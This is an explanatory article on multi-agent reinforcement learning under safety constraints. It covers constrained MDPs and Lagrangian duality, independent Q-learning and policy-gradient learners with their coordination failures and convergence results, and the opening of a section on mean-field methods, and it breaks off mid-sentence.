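# Independent learners and mean-field methods in multi-agent reinforcement learning, and why safety constraints make them harder

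## Reinforcement learning with one agent, with many agents and with constraints

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually comes to favour the actions that bring higher rewards. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn at once in the same surroundings. They might be warehouse robots that share aisles or traffic signals on one road network. A single controller could in principle choose for all of them, but it becomes too large to train as the group grows. Independent learning avoids that controller by having each agent run an ordinary single-agent algorithm as if it were alone. Mean-field methods also avoid it, by replacing the other agents with a statistical distribution, which suits large populations of similar agents.

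Many of these applications have limits as well as goals. Robots must not collide and drones must keep their distance, even when that slows them down. Safe reinforcement learning is the study of how agents can learn under such limits. Its theory is well developed for one agent, but much less is known about many agents without a central controller.

### One agent

The standard model is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a reward $r(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a transition probability $P(s'|s,a)$ of then moving to state $s'$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state.

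A policy's value is the total reward it can expect, with later rewards counting for less:

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big].$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma=0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of the same reward now. Discounting also keeps the infinite sum finite. The agent's task is to find the policy that maximizes $J(\pi)$, the average of $V^\pi(s)$ over the possible starting states. The agent usually does not know $P$ or $r$ and has to estimate what it needs from experience. This works because $P$ and $r$ stay fixed, so past experience is still evidence about what will happen next.

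### Many agents

A Markov game extends the model to $N$ agents. All of them act at once, and their joint action $\mathbf{a}=(a_1,\dots,a_N)$ determines both the next state, through $P(s'|s,\mathbf{a})$, and each agent's reward $r_i(s,\mathbf{a})$. In a fully cooperative game every agent receives the same reward.

Once rewards differ, "the best policy" stops being well defined, because what is best for one agent depends on what the others do. The usual substitute is the Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent can gain by switching alone:

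$$J_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})\;\ge\;J_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})\quad\text{for every agent } i \text{ and every alternative } \pi_i',$$

where $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the policies of everyone except $i$. An equilibrium need not be good, even for a team. Suppose two agents each pick A or B, and both earn 10 if they both pick A, 5 if they both pick B, and nothing if they differ. Both picking B is a Nash equilibrium, since whoever moves to A alone drops the pair from 5 to 0.

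A single controller can avoid such traps by choosing the whole joint action, but the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Ten agents with 5 actions each have $5^{10}=9{,}765{,}625$ joint actions in every state, and an eleventh agent raises the number to almost 49 million. Ten separate learners have only 50 actions to evaluate between them. A controller can also pick the actions one agent at a time, with each choice taking account of the earlier ones, which turns the product of the action counts into a sum (Amato, 2024, *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*). AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system, used a similar scheme to run all its units as a single agent. But each agent's action then depends on the earlier choices, so the group needs either a central controller or constant communication while it acts.

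Researchers therefore distinguish between who has information during training and who has it afterwards. Amato describes three arrangements. Under centralised training and execution, a controller sees all observations and chooses all actions, both during training and in use. Under centralised training for decentralised execution, the most common arrangement, the learning algorithm may use every agent's observations and actions, but each finished policy must run on its own agent's information. A typical design trains a "critic", a network that estimates how good a joint action $(a_1,\dots,a_N)$ is, and uses its estimates to improve policies of the form $\pi_i(a_i|o_i)$, where $o_i$ is agent $i$'s own observation. The designers discard the critic after training (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Under fully decentralised learning, each agent learns only from its own observations, its own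 actions and the reward.

"Decentralised" can thus mean that agents act separately after training together in a simulator, where they can settle who does what, or that they also learn separately in the field, without that chance. In *Fully Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Su and Lu (2024) attribute the shortage of convergence results in the second setting to the agents' lack of information about each other. When all agents see the full state, they can easily carry out a finished joint plan separately, since each agent looks up the state and takes its own action, but finding that plan without central coordination is hard. Private observations make the problem far harder. Computing an optimal policy for a Markov decision process takes time polynomial in the size of the problem, whereas the cooperative problem with private observations is, in Amato's summary,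 essentially doubly exponential.

### Adding a constraint

In this literature, "safety" means that the agents must keep some measurable quantity within a limit while they pursue reward. Amato contrasts this narrow meaning with the broader concerns of AI safety, such as systems that work at cross purposes or collude against other people.

The usual formal model is the constrained Markov decision process. It adds to the ordinary process a cost $c(s,a)$, for instance 1 for every collision and 0 otherwise, and a threshold $d$:

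$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d .$$

There can be several costs, each with its own threshold. A policy that meets all of them is feasible.

The limit applies to expected cost, which is an average over runs. If costs are not discounted, a policy that causes exactly one collision on every run has the same expected cost as one that causes ten collisions on a tenth of its runs and none on the rest, so the model treats them alike. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang et al., 2022) lists stricter versions, including constraints on the probability that total cost stays within its limit and constraints that must hold at every step. The expected-cost version is the most widely used because it is mathematically convenient. With several agents, the model must also specify whose costs count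 and who can observe them.

### Counting visits

The convenience comes from a change of variables. Instead of describing a policy by its action probabilities, describe it by how often it visits each state-action pair. The occupancy measure

$$x(s,a)=\sum_{t\ge 0}(1-\gamma)\,\gamma^{t}\,\Pr_{\pi}\big[(s_t,a_t)=(s,a)\big]$$

is that frequency, with later visits discounted and the whole scaled to add up to 1. Reward and cost are then plain weighted sums: $(1-\gamma)J(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,r(s,a)$, and likewise for $J_c$. The constrained problem becomes a linear programme, an optimisation in which the objective and all the constraints are linear:

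$$\max_{x\ge 0}\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,r(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,c(s,a)\le(1-\gamma)d,$$

$$\sum_{a}x(s,a)=\gamma\sum_{u,b}x(u,b)\,P(s|u,b)+(1-\gamma)\rho(s)\quad\text{for every state } s.$$

Here $\rho(s)$ is the probability of starting in $s$, and $u$ and $b$ run over the states and actions that might lead to $s$. The second line requires visits to a state to equal the starts there plus the transitions into it. Dividing each pair's frequency by the total for its state turns a solution back into a policy, $\pi(a|s)=x(s,a)/\sum_{a'}x(s,a')$.

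In a finite problem without constraints, some deterministic policy is always optimal, but under a constraint a random policy can earn more than any deterministic one. Suppose a robot has one state and two actions. The fast route earns 1 and adds 1 to risk each time, the slow route earns 0 and adds no risk, and average risk per step may not exceed 0.5. The linear programme maximises $x(\text{fast})$ subject to $x(\text{fast}) \le 0.5$, so the best policy chooses the fast route at random half the time and earns 0.5 per step on average. A deterministic policy would have to take the slow route and would earn nothing. Only limited randomisation is needed. For total costs without discounting, *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with a cemetery* (Piunovskiy and Zhang, 2023) proves that with $J$ constraints a mixture of at most $J+1$ deterministic policies is enough.

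### Putting a price on the constraint

The linear programme needs the transition probabilities, and one variable for every state-action pair. Learning algorithms mostly use a different route, the Lagrangian, which replaces the limit with a price $\lambda\ge 0$ per unit of cost:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)=J(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big).$$

The price $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier. For any fixed price, maximising $\mathcal{L}$ is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward $r-\lambda c$, so any standard algorithm will do. The price then adjusts to the result:

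$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\alpha\,(J_c(\pi)-d)\big),$$

with $\alpha$ a small step size. If the policy overspends, the price goes up. If there is slack, it comes down.

For every nonnegative Lagrange multiplier, the maximum of $\mathcal{L}$ over policies is at least the best feasible reward $P^\star$, because the penalty term never lowers the value of a policy with $J_c(\pi)\le d$. The dual value $D^\star$ is the lowest of these upper bounds over all multipliers. If the duality gap $D^\star-P^\star$ is zero, the Lagrangian method gives the true optimal value. If the gap is positive, no feasible policy can achieve $D^\star$.

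Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove that the duality gap is zero for one agent, given bounded rewards and Slater's condition. Slater's condition requires some policy to keep every constraint strictly within its limit. In the toy case the slow route does this, with a cost of 0 against a limit of 0.5. Altman (1998), in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, had already shown that there is no gap between the corresponding linear programmes for countable state spaces, under suitable conditions, whereas Paternain and colleagues work with continuous states and actions.

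The theorem is less obvious than it looks, because mixing two policies at each step does not generally average their values of $J$. Suppose a goal lies two steps ahead, and one policy always moves forward while the other always stays put. Choosing between them with a fair coin at every step reaches the goal in two steps a quarter of the time. Tossing the coin once at the start and following the chosen policy throughout reaches it half the time, which is the average of the two policies' success rates.

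The proof depends on the single coin. Let $P(\xi)$ be the best achievable reward when the constraint is tighter by an amount $\xi$. By a standard result in convex analysis, the duality gap is zero if Slater's condition holds and $P(\xi)$ is concave, meaning that the best reward at a halfway tightening is at least the average of the best rewards at the two extremes. Because the set of occupancy measures is convex, averaging the occupancy measures of the best policies for two levels of tightness gives the occupancy measure of another policy. That policy earns the average reward and meets the average constraint, so $P(\xi)$ is concave.

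In practice, policies are neural networks, which can only approximate arbitrary policies. Paternain and colleagues show that if the approximation error is at most $\epsilon$ in every state, the resulting loss is at most proportional to $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. They tested the method on a small grid where an agent must cross one of two bridges. The short route uses an unsafe bridge, which the agent must avoid with 99% probability. When they solved the penalized problem exactly at each step, the gap effectively disappeared. When they took only one approximate learning step per change in the penalty weight, the gap shrank more slowly, but the agent still learned to use the safe bridge. With a very coarse description of the grid, the agent failed to learn a successful policy.

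Zero gap guarantees that the optimal values match, but not that every policy optimal for the penalized problem meets the limit. In the toy case the right Lagrange multiplier is 1, and at that value every policy is optimal for the penalized problem, including the one that always takes the fast route and breaks the limit. At 0.99 the optimal policy always takes the fast route, and at 1.01 it always takes the slow one. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021), written by the same four researchers two years after the zero-gap paper, makes this point with an example in which no weighted sum of the rewards produces the desired policy. Its method includes the current multiplier in the agent's state and keeps updating it, so that the agent's actions over time follow the optimal mixture.

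### The claim that safety adds difficulty

The theory for a single agent is well developed. It also covers a team under a joint controller, since such a team is formally one agent with a very large action set. The duality gap is still zero, but the controller must choose among 9.8 million joint actions. The hard case is a constrained team without a joint controller.

In the April 2026 version of *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues list decentralised learning under safety constraints as one of five open problems. They write that researchers have studied decentralised learning, including independent learners and mean-field methods, "but safety adds extra difficulty", and they give three reasons. A global constraint often depends on the joint state of several agents, such as the distance between two drones, so no agent can evaluate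 it alone. Limited communication may keep agents from learning what the others are doing in time to react. And each agent's environment keeps changing because the others are learning too.

The list is a fair description of a hard problem, but it mixes the difficulties that safety constraints add with those that exist without them. A changing environment and poor communication cause trouble for independent learners even when there are no constraints. The first reason is more specific to safety, but it depends on what the agents observe. A team that can broadcast a shared reward could also broadcast a shared cost, and each agent would then know that the group had broken its limit, though not necessarily which agent was responsible. The list also leaves out the duality gap. The proof that this gap is zero requires a single source of randomness shared by the whole system, which agents that randomise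 separately do not have.

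## Independent learners: how they work, why they fail and when they converge

In *Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games*, Jordan, Barakat and He (2024) specify that an independent learner may observe the shared state, its own actions and its own rewards, but not the other agents' actions or policies. This keeps each agent's data private, but it causes difficulties even without safety constraints.

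### Two learning rules

Tan (1993), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared independent and cooperating agents that all used Q-learning. This algorithm keeps a table of values $Q(s,a)$, each an estimate of the total discounted reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well afterwards. In the independent version, agent $i$ keeps a table over its own actions only, and after every step it makes the update

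$$Q_i(s,a_i)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q_i(s,a_i)+\alpha\Big(r_i+\gamma\max_{u}Q_i(s',u)\Big).$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward the agent just received, $s'$ is the new state, $u$ runs over the agent's own actions, and $\alpha$ is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The large bracket estimates the value from the latest step, and the update moves the old estimate a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards it. The formula does not include the joint action, although both $r_i$ and $s'$ depend on it.

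Tan's agents were hunters chasing randomly moving prey on a grid. When one hunter could make a capture alone, independent hunters did far better than hunters that moved at random. Hunters that shared policies or past episodes learned faster than independent hunters but ended up performing no better. When a capture took two hunters, those that could sense their partners learned more slowly at first but reached a level of performance that independent hunters never did. But hunters with a very short field of view trained worse when they exchanged observations.

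The second common rule, independent policy gradient, adjusts the action probabilities directly:

$$\pi_i^{(t+1)}=\mathrm{Proj}\Big(\pi_i^{(t)}+\eta\,\nabla_{\pi_i}V^i(\pi^{(t)})\Big).$$

$V^i(\pi)$ is agent $i$'s expected reward when the agents follow the joint policy $\pi$. The gradient measures how that reward would change if agent $i$ shifted a little probability between its own actions while everyone else stood still. $\eta$ is the step size, and Proj maps the result back to the nearest valid set of probabilities. The exact gradient depends on every agent's policy, but agent $i$ can estimate it from its own experience. It plays an episode, adds up its rewards to get $R_i$, and uses

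$$R_i\sum_k\nabla\log\pi_i(a_{i,k}\,|\,s_k),$$

where $k$ counts the steps of the episode. Actions taken in high-reward episodes become more likely. All the agents do this at the same time.

### The moving target

Suppose for a moment that the other agents' policies are fixed. Agent $i$ then faces an ordinary Markov decision process, with transition probabilities

$$P_i(s'|s,a_i)=\sum_{a_{-i}}\pi_{-i}(a_{-i}|s)\,P(s'|s,a_i,a_{-i})$$

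and a reward averaged over the others' actions in the same way. The other agents have become part of the environment. The true transition function $P$ on the right never changes, but $P_i$ changes every time another agent updates its policy. This is non-stationarity.

Simultaneous learning undermines the usual convergence proof for Q-learning, which treats each update as a noisy measurement of one fixed quantity. As the learning rate shrinks, the noise averages out and the estimate settles. With several learners, updates made at different times measure different quantities, and their average need not approach any of those quantities. The Markov property also fails. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012) point out in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games* that the other agents' choices depend on past play, so from one agent's viewpoint the next state depends on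 history as well as the current state.

Stored experience also becomes outdated. Many deep reinforcement learning algorithms keep past steps in a replay buffer and train on them repeatedly. This is sound with a single agent, because the environment does not change. But an independent learner's old records reflect how the environment behaved under the other agents' old policies. A robot may hold a thousand records of an empty aisle from when its neighbour used a different aisle, with nothing in them to show that they are out of date.

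Exploration adds another kind of noise. Learners have to try actions that look inferior, and if each of $n$ agents does so with probability $\varepsilon$, the chance that at least one is exploring is $1-(1-\varepsilon)^n$. For ten agents that each explore 5% of the time, that chance is about 40%. An agent that receives a poor reward cannot tell whether its own action was bad, a partner was exploring, a partner has permanently changed its policy, or the environment is random.

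### The climbing game

A game with one state and three actions per agent is enough to show the damage. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, called it the climbing game. Both agents receive the same payoff:

| | Agent 2 plays 1 | Agent 2 plays 2 | Agent 2 plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays 1** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays 2** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
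| **Agent 1 plays 3** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The highest payoff is 11, which the agents get when both play action 1. But early in learning, each agent acts roughly at random. Against a partner choosing uniformly, agent 1's three actions earn −6.33, −5.67 and 1.67 on average, and agent 2's earn −6.33, −7.67 and 3.67. Action 3 looks best to both, so they begin by playing it together and earning 5.

They do not stay there, because that pair is not an equilibrium. While agent 2 keeps playing action 3, agent 1 discovers that action 2 pays 6. Once agent 1 has switched, agent 2 finds that action 2 pays 7. At that point neither can gain by moving alone, and learning stops 4 short of the optimum. To leave for action 1, an agent would need a partner that already played action 1 often enough. If the partner mixes only actions 1 and 2, and plays action 1 with probability $p$, action 1 is the better reply when

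$$11p-30(1-p)>-30p+7(1-p),$$

which means $p>37/78$, or about 47%. Occasional exploration comes nowhere near that.

The learners therefore converge, but to the wrong equilibrium. Claus and Boutilier state a theorem that independent Q-learners in cooperative repeated games of this kind reach an equilibrium with probability approaching 1, provided that learning rates shrink suitably, every action keeps being tried, and exploration fades away. The theorem does not determine which equilibrium they reach. Fading exploration also makes each further move towards an equilibrium take longer than the last.

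Seeing the partner's actions helped surprisingly little. Claus and Boutilier also tested "joint action learners", which estimate a value for every pair of actions and count how often the partner has taken each action. These agents could learn that the first pair gives a reward of 11. But they still chose actions by their average value against the partner's past behaviour, which is roughly what an independent learner estimates. They did better only when their exploration favoured actions with a high best-case reward.

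In a related game, both agents receive 10 if they choose the same one of two good actions, 2 if they both choose a third, mediocre action, and a variable penalty $k\le 0$ if they choose different good actions. All other combinations give 0. Against a random partner, each good action averages $(10+k)/3$ and the mediocre one averages $2/3$, so the mediocre action has the higher average when $k$ is below −8. Claus and Boutilier found that heavier penalties made the best outcome less likely. Matignon and colleagues got plain Q-learners to reach the optimum in 97% of runs even with a penalty of −100, but only by tuning how quickly exploration faded, and changing a single setting could make the learners fail.

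A Lagrange multiplier on a safety constraint changes the reward in the same way. If the penalty applies only when two agents' actions clash, raising the multiplier makes the negative entries in the payoff table more negative and leaves the rest unchanged. A team that coordinated easily without the penalty may then face something like the climbing game.

### Discounting bad results

Wei and Luke (2016), in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, study the fault behind the climbing game under the name "relative overgeneralization". An agent prefers an action that does tolerably with many partner actions to one that does very well with the right partner action. The fault comes from averaging, so one remedy is to stop averaging. An optimistic learner keeps the best result it has seen from each action:

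$$Q_i(a_i)\leftarrow\max\big(Q_i(a_i),\,r\big).$$

In the climbing game, agent 1's three estimates become 11, 7 and 5 and agent 2's become 11, 7 and 6, so both choose action 1. The optimistic algorithm, which Lauer and Riedmiller introduced in 2000, has a second rule for games with several equally good outcomes. An agent changes its policy only when its current action no longer has the highest estimate, so all agents stay with the first good combination they find. With both rules, the algorithm provably finds an optimal policy in deterministic cooperative games.

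Random rewards can mislead an optimistic learner. Suppose the middle cell of the climbing game gave a reward of 14 or 0 with equal probability. Its average would still be 7, but an optimistic learner would store 14 and rank action 2 above action 1.

Two compromises lie between the maximum and the average. Hysteretic learners, which Matignon and colleagues proposed, use one learning rate for results above the current estimate and a smaller one for results below it. Lenient learners begin close to optimistic and end close to ordinary. In Wei and Luke's version for repeated games, each action has a temperature $T(a)$ that starts at 50 and falls by 0.5% every time the agent takes that action. The agent always learns from a reward at or above its current estimate. It learns from a lower one only with probability

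$$1-e^{-1/(\theta\,T(a))},$$

where $\theta$ sets how long the leniency lasts. With $\theta=1$, the agent at first accepts about 2% of disappointing results. After some 780 tries of an action the temperature is near 1 and the share is 63%. By then, the reasoning goes, the partner has stopped acting at random, and a poor result is more likely to reflect the game itself.

Wei and Luke ran each method 10,000 times on the climbing game and on two versions with random payoffs and unchanged averages. The share of runs that ended at the best joint action was:

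| Learner | Fixed payoffs | Some payoffs random | All payoffs random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 16.6% | 18.2% | 17.6% |
| Optimistic | 100% | 28.2% | 38.7% |
| Hysteretic | 100% | 74.5% | 25.6% |
| Lenient | 99.99% | 99.3% | 90.2% |

Matignon and colleagues, using their own tuning, had found almost the same rate, 16%, for ordinary Q-learning on the fixed game. The lenient learner is clearly the most robust here, but the test conditions favored it. Each run lasted 15,000 plays, which is a lot of data for nine cells. The learner started from the lowest possible reward in the game, which had to be known in advance. Wei and Luke also tuned $\theta$ to each game, from 10 when every payoff was random to 10 million when none was, and at 10 million the rule is practically the optimistic one. Choosing $\theta$ well therefore requires some idea of how random the game is.

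All three remedies cause problems for safety because they give less weight to low rewards, on the assumption that a partner's mistakes caused them. If the −30 stood for a collision, an optimistic learner would ignore the collisions that a safety limit has to count.

### Results on benchmarks

The matrix games suggest that independent learning should do badly on harder tasks. Often it does not. The result that changed many researchers' minds came from Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* In that benchmark a team of units, each with its own limited view, fights an army run by the game's built-in AI. The researchers trained the units with independent PPO. PPO, or proximal policy optimization, is a policy gradient method that limits how much each round of training can change a policy. It compares an action's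 new probability with its old one through the ratio $\rho=\pi_{\text{new}}(a|o)/\pi_{\text{old}}(a|o)$, where $o$ is what the agent observes, and maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho A,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)\Big].$$

$A$ is the advantage, an estimate of how much better the action was than the agent's usual behaviour. With $\epsilon=0.2$, if an action with a positive advantage had probability 0.5 at the start of the round, raising its probability above 0.6 does not increase the objective any further in that round.

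The natural comparison was with MAPPO, which also uses PPO but trains with a centralised critic. On a hard map called "corridor", independent PPO won 80% of test games and MAPPO won none. On two other hard maps, independent PPO won 60% to MAPPO's 9% and 90% to MAPPO's 80%. Both methods won nearly every game on two easy maps. The MAPPO figures came from a separate group's paper, but Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also tested their own system with a critic that saw the full state, and this version did substantially worse on a selection of hard maps.

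Clipping may protect independent learners against non-stationarity. When it was removed, performance collapsed on all six maps tested. Lowering the learning rate of the unclipped version did not produce the same gain, so the benefit does not seem to come from slower learning by every agent, which would make each one's environment change more gradually. One hypothesis is that clipping instead blocks the occasional disastrous update.

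Two features of the experiment limit how far its results generalize. The agents shared network weights, so each one learned from the whole team's experience, which is more than Jordan and colleagues allow an independent learner. The StarCraft maps also apparently lack the trap found in the climbing game. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues showed separately that independent PPO can fall into that trap, and they suggest that fighting a battle over many steps breaks one hard simultaneous choice into a series of easier ones.

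Results from later benchmarks are mixed. *TABX* (2026), which introduces a fast battle simulator, found independent PPO and MAPPO both strong in most scenarios, with independent PPO ahead in three of them. Among methods that learn action values, independent learning usually did worse. QMIX, which combines the agents' separate values into a team value during training, beat independent Q-learning in several scenarios.

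Centralised training does not guarantee a good score. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) ranked MAPPO among the most consistent methods on cooperative tasks. But QMIX failed completely on a warehouse task and on many foraging tasks, and COMA, which like MAPPO has a centralised critic, was one of the weakest methods overall.

Such scores are also a poor measure of how often agents get in each other's way, which is usually what a safety limit restricts. *Coordination Matters* (Cardei, Landers and Doryab, 2026) presents a test environment in which agents choose tasks at different locations. If several choose the same task, the nearest one keeps it and the rest lose a turn. Policies with almost the same total reward differed substantially in how their agents coordinated. Adding an explicit penalty for clashes changed the agents' behaviour but barely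 changed task reward.

### Markov potential games

There is one large class of games in which independent policy gradient provably converges. Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, define a Markov potential game as one that has, for each state $s$, a function $\Phi_s$ of the joint policy such that

$$\Phi_s(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})-\Phi_s(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})=V^i_s(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})-V^i_s(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})$$

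for every agent $i$ and all policies $\pi_i$, $\pi_i'$ and $\pi_{-i}$. Whenever one agent changes its policy alone, its own expected reward and the common potential change by the same amount. Equivalently, each agent's value is the potential plus a term that depends only on the others:

$$V^i_s(\pi)=\Phi_s(\pi)+U^i_s(\pi_{-i}).$$

In a fully cooperative game, the potential is the shared value (Alatur, He and colleagues, 2023, *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games*). Markov potential games also include some games where the agents have separate interests, such as certain models of traffic congestion. The agents do not need to know the potential.

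It is not enough for the game to have a potential in each state separately. Leonardos and colleagues give an example with two states and two agents, A and B. In state 0, A receives 2 and B receives nothing, and in state 1 the rewards are reversed. Actions don't affect these immediate rewards, so each state on its own is trivially a potential game. The agents conflict only over the next state, which changes when their actions differ and stays the same when they match. In state 0, A gains from matching and B from differing, so each can exploit any fixed choice by the other.

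When a potential does exist, the convergence proof goes through a chain of fairly simple steps.

1. The term $U^i$ does not depend on agent $i$'s policy, so it vanishes when agent $i$ takes a gradient. Hence $\nabla_{\pi_i}V^i=\nabla_{\pi_i}\Phi$. An agent that climbs its own reward is climbing its own coordinates of the potential.
2. Each agent projects its policy back onto valid probabilities separately. Doing so for all the agents gives the same result as projecting the whole joint policy at once. Together, the simultaneous independent updates are exactly one gradient step on $\Phi$.
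3. Agents that move at the same time could still overshoot. The slope of $\Phi$, however, can change only at a limited rate, at most $2n\gamma A_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^3$ per unit of change in the joint policy, where $n$ is the number of agents and $A_{\max}$ the largest number of actions any of them has. If the common step size is the inverse of that bound, every step that changes the policies raises $\Phi$.
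4. The potential is bounded, so it cannot keep rising by large amounts. Sooner or later there is a step that hardly changes anything, which means the gradient offers almost no local improvement.
5. With the others fixed, agent $i$ faces a single-agent problem, and for those a known result called gradient domination rules out poor stopping points: if no small change helps much, no large change does either. This holds for every agent, so the joint policy is an approximate Nash equilibrium.

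The third step is where non-stationarity stops being a problem. The other agents' changes still alter agent $i$'s environment, but for small enough steps their combined effect on the potential is upward. When the agents know their exact gradients, they reach a policy from which no one can gain more than $\epsilon$ after a number of iterations of order $1/\epsilon^2$. The full bound is

$$T=\frac{16\,n\,\gamma\,D^2\,S\,A_{\max}\,\Phi_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^5\,\epsilon^2},$$

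where $S$ is the number of states, $\Phi_{\max}$ bounds the potential, and $D$ measures how much more often some policy can visit a state than the starting distribution does. The number of agents enters in proportion, through $n$, whereas a joint controller's action set grows exponentially.

Agents that must estimate their gradients from play need many more iterations, of order $1/\epsilon^6$, where $\epsilon$ is the permitted error. They must also keep exploring, because the estimates become highly variable as action probabilities approach zero. Jordan and colleagues list the improvements that followed. Ding and colleagues reduced the exponent to 5 with a method that also handles large state spaces, and Mao and colleagues reduced it to 4.5 by making the gradient estimates less noisy. Song and colleagues' algorithm, in which agents take turns, needs samples of order $1/\epsilon^3$. Halving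 the permitted error multiplies the data by 64 under the original bound, by about 23 under the best of these independent ones, and by 8 if the agents take turns. These are upper bounds, so they do not prove that independence itself makes that much data necessary. All of them are for games without constraints, and extending independent learning to potential games with a shared constraint took separate work.

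The step sizes for which convergence is guaranteed are also far smaller than those used in practice. Leonardos and colleagues tested the method on eight agents choosing among four facilities. An agent's reward rose with the number of agents at its facility, but if more than half of them chose the same one, the game moved to a second state where everyone's reward was much lower. To return to the first state, they had to spread out evenly, two to a facility. The agents learned to do this in all ten runs, and in the first state they learned to split between the two most valuable facilities, four in each. They converged with a step size of 0.0001, although the theorem guarantees convergence only at about 0.00000002. At 0.001 they no longer converged reliably.

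The theorem's limits matter more than its constants. It covers only finite games in which every agent sees the full state, and it guarantees that some policy reached during learning is an approximate equilibrium, not that the last one is. Most important, the equilibrium can be poor. The climbing game is a Markov potential game whose potential is the payoff. Agents that follow exact gradients in small steps from a uniform start take the same route as Claus and Boutilier's Q-learners, moving first towards the action pair with payoff 5 and then to the one with payoff 7. The potential rises throughout, and this outcome satisfies the theorem.

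### Games without a common potential

Two-player zero-sum games, in which one agent's gain is the other's loss, lack such a potential except in trivial cases, and simultaneous gradient steps can then lead away from equilibrium. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails, and player 1 wins a point from player 2 if they match and loses one if they differ. Let $x$ and $y$ measure each player's bias towards heads on a scale from −1 to 1. Player 1's expected gain is $xy$, and the equilibrium is at $x=y=0$. A simultaneous gradient step of size $\eta$ changes $x$ to $x+\eta y$ and $y$ to $y-\eta x$, so that

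$$(x+\eta y)^2+(y-\eta x)^2=(1+\eta^2)(x^2+y^2).$$

Every step takes the players further from equilibrium, until one of them reaches the edge of the scale.

Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich proved in 2020 that independent policy gradient can succeed in two-player zero-sum Markov games if one player learns much more slowly than the other. The fast player then has time to respond almost optimally to each of the slow player's policies. The players don't have to communicate during play, but they must agree beforehand on who will learn slowly. Leonardos and colleagues note that the result depends on the fact that, in these games, the highest payoff one player can guarantee itself equals the lowest payoff to which the other can hold it. General games with many players have no equivalent property.

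For general games, researchers often settle for a coarse correlated equilibrium, which is a weaker goal than a Nash equilibrium. A shared random signal recommends an action to each agent, and no agent can gain by deciding in advance to ignore its recommendations. Such an equilibrium is easy to compute in a game played once. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang showed in 2022 that it is hard to compute in discounted Markov games if the recommendations may depend only on the current state. Even with two players who move in turn, finding an approximate equilibrium of this kind is PPAD-hard, which means it is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an ordinary two-player game, for which no efficient algorithm is known. This difficulty is computational, so it remains even when the players know the whole game and share all their information.

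V-learning (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) gets around this by letting the recommendations depend on more than the current state. It applies to games of fixed length. Each agent keeps one value per state and chooses its actions there with an algorithm designed for rewards that an opponent may change at will, so it doesn't assume a stationary environment. The number of episodes needed grows with the size of the largest individual action set, not with the number of joint actions. The agents learn without seeing each other's actions, but to execute the resulting policy they need a common random seed, which determines the stage of their past learning that they all replay. The result is therefore not a product policy, in which each agent randomises separately.

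## Mean-field methods: replacing the other agents with a distribution

Mean-field methods track how many agents are in each state or taking each action, but not which agents they are. They use more information than an independent learner, which leaves the other agents out of its estimates, and less than a joint controller, which tracks every agent. The idea comes from statistical physics, where researchers study huge numbers of identical particles through their average effect on one another.

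Replacing the other agents with a distribution can greatly reduce the number of states. There are $5^{100}$ ways to place a hundred robots in five zones, or about $8\times10^{69}$. If only the number of robots in each zone matters, there are about 4.6 million. With an infinite population, five fractions that add up to 1 describe the whole group, and the description no longer depends on the number of agents. This simplification requires that the agents be interchangeable and that the others affect each agent only through their distribution.

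Researchers use the term "mean-field" for three different things. Mean-field Q-learning simplifies learning in a finite group by having each agent consider its neighbours' average action instead of their individual actions. Mean-field control looks for the policy that is best for a whole population when everyone follows it. A mean-field game looks for a policy that no single member would want to abandon. Mean-field control and mean-field games can give different policies for the same problem, and all three approaches differ in what the agents have to know.

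### Mean-field Q-learning

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2018), in *Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, start from a Q-function over joint actions. Suppose agent $i$ has $K$ neighbours. Their first step is to assume that the Q-function is an average of pairwise terms, one for each neighbour $k$:

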